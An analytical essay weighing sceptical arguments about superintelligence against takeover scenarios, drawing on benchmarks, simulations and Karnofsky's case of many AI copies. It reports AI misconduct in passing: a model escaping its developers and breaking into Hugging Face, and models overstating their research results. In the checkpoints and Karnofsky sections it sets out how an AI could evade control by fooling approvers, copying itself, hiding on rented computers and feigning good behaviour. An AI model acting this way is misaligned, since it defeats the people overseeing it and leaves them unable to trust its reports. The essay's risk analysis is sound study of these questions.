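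Events in 2026 gave them some support. Smith notes that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, yet most people still commuted to the same jobs and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. This may be because institutions are slow, or because intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks of intelligence as a ratio with a best possible value, so that improving it is like "making the ball rounder" and eventually brings little further benefit.

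Chaos gives one reason to expect such limits. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Reasoning cannot recover information that the instruments missed. *The Power of Intelligence* therefore questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited.

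Neither point settles the matter. The AI systems of 2026 were mostly doing what their users asked, so a calm economy is weak evidence of what a hostile system could do. And a machine would not have to predict the distant future to win a conflict with people. It would only have to correct course faster and better than they did. A pilot in turbulence cannot forecast each gust but keeps the aircraft level by correcting after every one.

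### Chess with a handicap

Chess is a rare case where we can measure how many resources an advantage in skill is worth, because a strong player can give up pieces before the game starts. In January 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, with a rating of almost 2,800. Komodo started two games a pawn down and a third without a rook, while Nakamura was without a knight. Nakamura drew all three. In the fourth, he began with four extra moves and lost, so Komodo won the match 2½ to 1½.

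A bigger handicap reversed the result. In 2020 a later version of Komodo played without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, whose rating was about 2,500. Players count a knight as worth about three pawns. Smerdon won 5–1, though Komodo would have easily beaten him in an even game.

Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and these have won fast games against grandmasters while a knight down. An ordinary engine tends to choose moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, and against best replies a missing knight usually loses the game. An engine trained on handicap games learns to create positions in which people make mistakes. So the handicap that skill can overcome depends partly on how well the stronger side can predict the weaker side's mistakes, and on how little time the weaker side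 has to think. However skilled it is, an engine with only a king cannot win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that even a small advantage would be enough if a machine had it consistently. Its example is the video game Dota 2, in which ratings run from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player has about 2,000. If every 1,500 points tripled the odds of winning, the best players, who are eight such steps above the average, would be favored over an average player by 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

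The essay leaves out the stakes each side starts with, and a simple betting game shows why they matter. Two players have 200 chips between them and bet one chip a round until one of them has everything. The machine is slightly or clearly better than its human opponent in each round, and its chance of ending up with all the chips is as follows:

| Machine's chance of winning each round | Starts with 1 chip | Starts with 10 chips | Starts with 100 chips |
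|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 51% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

As the essay claims, an edge of one percentage point is almost always enough to win when both players start with equal stakes, but a machine that starts with a single chip will almost always lose it despite the same edge. A machine with few resources would therefore need either a large advantage or someone to supply it with more resources. The game also requires the human player to keep betting to the last chip, whereas a real person who noticed the losses might stop playing.

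Chess is misleading in similar ways. Both players can see the whole board, they take turns, and neither can add new pieces or switch the other off. People who discovered a hostile machine would bring in more resources and try to switch it off. But chess may also understate the value of intelligence, because an engine cannot bribe its opponent's pieces or invent a new one, and a superintelligence might do the equivalent in the real world. The handicap matches show that superior skill can make up for a modest shortage of resources but not a large one, and they don't show how large a shortage it could overcome outside chess.

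### The limit set by experiments

Even a machine with ample resources would have to learn things that nobody knows yet, and some of them can only be learned by experiment. Testing a drug takes weeks in animals and years in people, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait for cells to grow.

Suppose a project takes ten years, four of which are physical testing that can't be sped up. If a machine does the other six years of work ten times faster, the project takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years, a little over twice as fast. Even if the machine did that work instantly, the project would still take four years, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times.

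This assumes that the machine runs the same tests as people would, and a cleverer researcher would choose better ones. Luuk's model tries to allow for that. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability *β* it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*, and the speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

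speed-up = [*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*r*] ÷ [*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂)*r*]

Suppose the superintelligence has *β*₁ = 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has *β*₂ = 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary researcher often picks a productive one by chance. If 5% are productive, it is 6.2 times as fast. As the productive share *r* approaches zero, the ratio of their speeds approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so the superintelligence is never more than nine times as fast, however hard the problem is.

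Luuk then ran simulations in which agents searched 100 real hypotheses, some of them testable only after others had been confirmed. In most of the settings the real hypotheses were mixed with nine times as many duds. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. In some runs, ten of the most important steps also needed an authorisation that took extra time. The average times to finish, over 100 runs each, were:

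| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Digital, no authorisation | 90 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always made the best available choice needed 902 units of time in physical research without authorisation, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Luuk concludes that intelligence can eliminate wasted tests but not necessary ones.

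The bound is less informative than it looks. The model defines intelligence as the probability of making the best choice, which cannot exceed 100%, so there had to be a ceiling. Its height depends on how often people already make the best choice. If human researchers pick the best hypothesis one time in a thousand, the ceiling for the same superintelligence is 900, but nobody has measured how often they do. In a simulation of physical research, the superintelligence was about 80 times as fast as an agent that did slightly worse than one in a thousand.

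A stronger version of the reply that a better mind needs fewer experiments is that it could also learn more from each one. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. A cleverer technician numbers the samples in binary and makes ten pools, one for each digit position, each containing the samples with a 1 in that position. The ten results give the digits of the infected sample's number, and all ten tests can run at the same time. Luuk's agents cannot do this, because each of their tests settles a single hypothesis.

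Better design has a limit too. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no intelligence could be sure of finding the infected sample with fewer than ten. But people could be far from the limit without knowing it, as someone who used 999 tests instead of ten would be. In the ten-year project, a machine that did the other work ten times faster and needed only a tenth of the testing would finish in 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 year.

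A superintelligence might also reason its way to an answer from existing data. Luuk replies that such answers become knowledge only when someone confirms them, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Confirmation is a good standard for science, but an attacker could act without it. Someone who has five plans and thinks each has an even chance of working can try all five. Luuk also grants that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, but the simulation keeps the length of a test fixed.

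The need to run experiments seems likely to slow a superintelligence down, though nobody can say by how much. The delay would be longest if it had to invent a new physical technology before it could act. Luuk accepts that it could avoid most of the delay by seizing an existing weapon or control system, or by working entirely through software, where tests take seconds. In either case, the outcome would depend on whether people could stop it from gaining control.

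### Checkpoints after superintelligence

Some sceptics believe that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Other writers put most of the checkpoints later. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the entire economy, and that it could not use weapons of mass destruction unless it had access to them. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people could switch off an AI that turned hostile.

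Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at planning and persuasion as well as at science. It could make money on financial markets, find unknown flaws in software, and hack into weapons systems without permission. Before anyone tried to shut it down, it could have copied itself to other computers, threatened reprisals, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious damage.

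Each of these is possible, but the list leaves out the obstacles a capable machine would face. Trading requires an account and starting money. A copy of a very large model needs expensive computers, and their owners may notice it running. A weapon with no network connection cannot be hacked remotely. Luuk argues more generally that a takeover would require a machine to find a flaw, get the access needed to exploit it, and finish before anyone responded. Whether it could do all that depends on how people have built the particular system. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) likewise criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

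The checkpoints differ in strength, and dependence on human labour is probably weaker than it sounds. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers have argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it needed them, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. That need would give it a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge. Farmers depend on their cattle and still decide where the cattle live and when they die. Dependence on human labour would therefore delay extinction until the economy was fully automated, but it wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from taking control sooner.

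Shutting down an AI system works best early, while it runs in a few known places and its operators can still do without it. Noticing the danger in time is harder, because a machine that expected resistance would try to look harmless. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped its developers' computers, though it was far from superintelligent.

Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is more promising, but its value depends on whether they judge independently and whether people investigate failed attempts and act on what they find. Suppose that five officials must all agree, and that a machine has a 50% chance of fooling each one. It fools all five only 3% of the time if their judgements are independent, but 50% of the time if one lie works on all of them or on none. Even with independent judgements, a machine that could try 100 times without anyone noticing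 its failures would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure had a 20% chance of exposing it and ending its attempts, its overall chance of success would fall to about 14%.

In the digital setting of Luuk's simulations, such authorisation gates made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. This removed much of the superintelligent agent's lead, but it still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. Although a real official can refuse authorisation, in the simulations it was always granted eventually.

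The first checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, which people would make before there was one to outwit. Swoboda and colleagues consider this checkpoint more promising than the rest, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The later checkpoints also need early decisions, because people would have to install separate approvals and physical keys before a hostile system could interfere. Luuk expects companies to resist, because approvals slow their products down and restrictions make them less useful.

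## Do today's AI systems show a path to superiority over people?

A decision not to build superintelligence matters only if somebody could build it, and several prominent computer scientists think that nobody is close. They make four different claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing:

- Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot reach human-level AI, let alone superintelligence.
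- Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence by any method.
- Progress is too gradual for one AI system to leap ahead of everyone.
- The whole idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

LeCun doubts language models more than he doubts the goal of superintelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build machines that observe and act in the physical world as people do. Newport doubts both, and thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. But he also points out that the systems that predict protein structures, drive cars and win at board games have little to do with language models. So even proof that language models cannot lead to superintelligence would not rule out other kinds of AI.

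### What language models lack

Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun told a podcast in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He argued that these models learn to predict text but never come to understand the world it describes. In a talk that Brown University (2026) covered in April, he said that machines need a "world model", which predicts the effects of a given action. A robot with a good world model could plan how to carry a full cup across a room by comparing the likely results of different movements before making any. LeCun would train such models on video, sound and scientific data.

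LeCun points to everyday failures as evidence. Language models can pass the bar exam, but he called them "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

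The claim from 2025 is hard to test because developers no longer rely on scaling alone. They also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length before replying. LeCun's description of what language models lack is easier to test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games on coloured grids. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

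By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 30-point gap suggests how much a model's score can depend on the software around it.

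To do well on an unfamiliar game, a model has to learn what its actions do and use that knowledge to plan, which is close to what LeCun thought language models could not do. But the game grids contain no noise, and a wrong move does no damage. Footage from a factory floor is noisy, and a robot cannot undo dropping a cup. Success on these games therefore refutes the broader claim that language models cannot handle new situations, but not LeCun's claim about physical signals.

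### A year of proofs

LeCun had little choice but to exempt mathematics. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and, six days before he spoke in Seoul, released results on 372 of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems, or nearly 6% of the 4,000) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of the theorems "complete science fiction".

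On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier single-year record was four. As recently as August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had described acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to measure.

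djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that the models are not mostly finding odd counterexamples by brute search. There is some truth in the objection that they only recombine what people already knew. Roman Sauer, another mathematician whose reaction Proofs and Prompts published, recognised a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But he also remarked that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Most of them are therefore also reusing existing knowledge, if that includes applying a known trick where nobody had thought to use it.

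The announcements exaggerate how reliably models succeed, because companies seldom publish their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore set the problems in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or inspired. Five AI models worked on them without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. They had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

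Most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of those 68 problems in a year, so a score of 3% doesn't show that the models are worse than people. It does show that they are unreliable on any given hard problem, but a system that can attempt thousands of problems at low cost may solve more than a whole profession even if it usually fails.

Proofs are not a form of power either. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually.

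### Work without an answer key

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof. A model can therefore discard its failed attempts, and its developers can train it on the successful ones. Most jobs offer no such check; for example, no existing program can check whether a research plan is worth a year of work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

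*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

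These are a few tasks from one organisation, and its staff set the standard. Even so, the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks miss much of what an employer pays for. Mowshowitz notes that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for roughly human-level AI, and "jagged" means that it is very good at some things and poor at others that people find no harder.

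AI's uneven performance supports the sceptics in one respect, since a system that cannot distinguish its good work from its bad is not superior to people across nearly all cognitive tasks. But progress doesn't appear to have stalled, as Fable's average in November was 17 points higher than its predecessor's in October.

### Good's intelligence explosion

AI systems might not need to be good at everything if they were good enough at improving AI. In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

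Good's argument begins with a machine that already outclasses everyone, so it cannot explain how anyone would get that far. Modern versions begin earlier, with AI that helps people do AI research. That help is not enough for an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that researchers take 12 months to double AI's capability on some measure, and that better AI speeds up their later work. What happens next depends on whether the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty:

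| Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Doublings after 24 months | After 48 months | After 59 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 125% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so mathematically capability becomes infinite after five years. In practice, chips, electricity or possible improvements would run out first. Two years in, this explosion would still look much like steady growth. If each doubling instead takes 125% as long as the one before, AI may still be speeding up research a great deal, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

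An intelligence explosion also requires AI to do nearly all the work, because any step left to people would limit the pace, as slow experiments do.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years of research had produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. In experiments on self-improvement, gains levelled off after one or two cycles. People came up with every major technical advance from 2023 to 2025, and set the goals and data for every training run. El Louadi also argued that performance follows smooth mathematical laws as developers add data and computing power, with no sign of a sudden change. Progress was also getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in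 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The last two points are weak. El Louadi's smooth curve of progress comes from a standard formula that converts growth in computing power into predicted performance. The curve could bend only if the growth in computing power bent first, so we cannot use it to tell whether AI had begun to improve the methods themselves. A simpler explanation for the exam results is that nobody can score above 100%. A student who goes from 60% to 80% and then to 90% has halved her errors both times, even though her second gain was half the first.

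The argument that people had supplied the ideas was stronger in 2025 than it is now. El Louadi conceded that data up to that year could not rule out a later acceleration, and within a year outside investigators had found an acceleration.

### AI in AI research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They took no payment, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and held about 15 interviews.

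The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026) explained in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because it said the evidence could help rival developers.

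This is the first serious evidence that part of Good's loop is running, and it makes Newport's description of self-improvement as a 1960s "trope" look out of date. But an intelligence explosion would require a company's speed to keep rising, rather than double once and level off, and a single year of faster progress cannot show whether it will.

AI has been less impressive in tests of whether it can supply the ideas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already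 had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both sets of results.

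These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Suppose 60% of the time in a research project goes on engineering and 40% on choosing ideas and judging results. If AI makes the engineering six times as fast, a 100-day project takes 50 days, because the engineering takes 10 days instead of 60. The laboratory moves twice as fast although AI has invented nothing. To go much faster, it would need AI that could also choose ideas and judge results.

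Nobody knows how close AI is to doing so. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The Epoch test was also hard, since most human researchers never invent a training method that beats the current best. But in Epoch's tests and its staff's own tasks, AI systems overrated their results and favored their first ideas. Those faults would do the most harm in a research loop with no people in it, because a system that trusted its own bad results would build its next version on them.

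### Does anyone know how?

Developers had no design for a machine that proves famous conjectures. They trained larger systems in better ways and then found out what the systems could do. This is more like breeding wheat, which farmers improved for thousands of years before anyone understood genes, than like engineering a bridge. So although Newport is right that nobody has a design for a superintelligence, this is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody will build one. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date.

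Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, rejects one argument for how AI could reach superintelligence. In an interview with the newspaper *Libération*, he attributed to Hinton the belief that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. In this account, they could then make as many copies as they liked and pool what the copies learned, until growth became exponential. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

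Hinton's conclusion doesn't depend on the step about the brain, because a machine could outthink people without working the way a brain does. A trained model is a file, so copying it is routine. Jordan's scepticism is strongest against the last step, because a million copies trained on the same books may make the same mistakes, and pooling their experience might add little. METR's evidence of faster progress comes from people and AI working together, and no one has shown that copies of a model can produce accelerating growth on their own.

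The number of missing innovations is a matter of judgement, and expert judgement about AI was poor in 2026. Santens, who knew his field well, considered a theorem science fiction shortly before a machine proved it. Such surprises are a reason to be less confident in Newport's view that "many, many" innovations are missing. But they don't show that the number is small, because unexpected success in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, may not carry over to fields where they can't.

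### Sudden or gradual

In Seoul, LeCun also argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so an AI with something like superpowers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity, 박 reported. His argument makes claims about both how fast AI improves and how far one AI could get ahead of its rivals.

The claim about speed now looks doubtful, at least for particular abilities. Models went from under 1% to over 70% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. Such jumps can happen even when the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see almost no successes for years and then a sudden jump. A smooth trend in an average score therefore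 does not guarantee ample warning about a dangerous skill.

The claim about rivals has held up better. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index of capabilities, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering, and no company had a public model far ahead at everything. An intelligence explosion inside one company could change that, because even a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability as progress sped up. If two laboratories start level and one keeps the old rate of progress while the other doubles it, after a year the faster one will be ahead by a year of progress at the old rate. METR's result of 1.4 when other companies' models are included gives no clear sign of such a split, but it covers only one year.

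Gradual progress can still end in superintelligence. If LeCun is right about the pace, though, people would have more time to notice trouble and respond.

### Is the idea coherent?

Jordan told Cerf's newspaper that superintelligence was a science-fiction term, though "not absurd". Narayanan and Kapoor go further and regard the usual concept as incoherent. The evidence of 2026 gives their view some support. If a model can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet cannot reliably identify which of its own findings matter, intelligence looks more like a bundle of skills than a single measurable quantity. It is then unclear what it would mean for a machine to be twice as intelligent as Einstein.

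Defining superintelligence by performance on tasks avoids the need for a single scale of intelligence. It only requires comparing a system with the best people on each task in a long list. Similarly, one decathlete can beat another in all ten events even though no single unit measures both a javelin throw and a hurdle race.

A reader's comment under Newport's essay makes a more technical objection, based on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can sometimes see that such a statement is true, so they can do something that no machine can. Even if this were right, it would apply only to infallible machines that follow a fixed set of axioms. The commenter grants that a machine that sometimes made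 mistakes might surpass people at most work, but would not call it superintelligent. That is a dispute about terminology, and a machine could make mistakes, as the best human strategists do, and still be dangerous.

So the charge of incoherence fails against the task-based definition, though it is a fair criticism of vague claims about machines a thousand times smarter than people.

### How soon, and what follows

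Forecasts in November 2026 ranged from two years to well over a decade, partly because forecasters were predicting different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term to mean, roughly, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a less demanding standard than matching experts.

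Earlier in the year, Patel, the podcaster, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he instead predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Extending that progress to other fields is questionable if mathematics is special because computers can check its results, though much AI research also produces numbers that a machine can check.

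In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. This is compatible with Legg's forecast, because AI could match typical people in 2027 and still take years to pass every expert. Erdil disagrees more directly with Patel about how quickly progress in research would spread to everything else.

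Even the slower forecast does not justify dismissing the threat. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also has "zero concerns" about the rogue AI incidents of 2026, which he blames on badly designed containment. Many of the people he criticises agree with him about current systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

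AI cannot yet surpass people, so a superintelligence will not take over this year. But this doesn't tell us what would happen if somebody built one, just as the absence of a working reactor in 1938 didn't mean that a nuclear bomb would be harmless. A sceptic needs a separate argument that a superintelligence would be safe. LeCun argues that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, and they could not do the same after an AI accident that left nobody able to investigate.

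## Could AI no smarter than people take control?

Doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence would be much less reassuring if AI could seize control without being one. Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that it could.

Karnofsky imagined people running many copies of an AI system that could do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer. He then supposed that, "for some weird reason", the copies worked together to overthrow humanity. He left the reason for later essays and asked only whether the copies could win. He thought they could, because they might soon rival humanity in numbers and resources.

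### How many copies?

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run a great many copies of it afterwards. Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such AI arrives around 2036:

1. Training takes about 10³⁰ operations, or single steps of arithmetic.
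2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, or 317 million copies running for a year each.

Karnofsky rounded this to 300 million, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people.

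The number is much smaller for real language models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Running the model takes two operations per parameter for each token it produces. The computing power used for training could therefore produce about three tokens for every token of training text, whatever the model's size. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same computing power could produce about 47 trillion tokens, enough for 150,000 copies to each write ten tokens a second (about three times the pace of ordinary speech) for a year.

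A force of 150,000 is about 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's. Training on more text would raise the number in proportion, while models that reason at length before acting would get less done with the same output. But the number could grow beyond what the training budget implies, because AI companies also buy computers to serve their customers, and Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. If 150,000 copies doubled in number every six months, they would reach 300 million in about five and a half years. Today's figures are therefore evidence against a force of that size appearing all at once, but not against one that grows while people profit from its work.

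### Advantages other than cleverness

A copy could also do more than a person of equal ability. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that never stopped would work the hours of more than four people. If its hardware allowed, a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. At ten times human speed, a copy would finish a 40-hour analysis in four hours. The extra speed would help most in a conflict over computer systems, where people might have only hours to respond, and least where a plan had to wait for a factory or an experiment.

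Copies also share knowledge easily. If one copy learns how a company approves payments, it can send its notes to the rest. But the copies may share blind spots too, so a test that catches one copy might catch them all.

Coordination is harder to predict. Copies of one system might trust each other more than human conspirators do, because each could guess how the others think. But copies with the same character can still have conflicting interests. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the last seat in a lifeboat, and if rival companies each used a copy of the same model, those copies might try to defeat each other.

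A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If 1,200 copies are plotting something and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plot away, there is only a 30% chance that it stays secret. Among 300 million copies, even a one-in-a-million chance would produce about 300 informers. Adding copies would make exposure more likely unless they were so alike that either all of them kept the secret or none did.

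### Could people switch them off?

Karnofsky uses a thought experiment to answer the obvious objection that software has no body and people control the power supply. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, governments would be right to worry. Hostile AI systems could likewise use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to act for them. They could hide on rented computers, or stay on a company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs.

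He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In many revolutions, people put up with a government for years, then rose up quickly once they saw others would join them. AI systems might similarly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. Keeping the number of copies low would create a different danger, because a single escaped copy would have plenty of idle computers to use and few competitors for them.

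Others hope for a balance of power, in which AI systems that belong to many companies and governments keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems all sided with each other against people. That is true, but it depends on his starting assumption. If a third of 300 million systems turned hostile and the rest stayed loyal, people would have a two-to-one advantage in AI as well as their own armies and police. His argument therefore works only if misalignment is widespread and the misaligned systems have compatible goals. Companies use similar training methods, which might produce similar flaws, but nobody has shown that similar flaws would lead the systems to cooperate against people.

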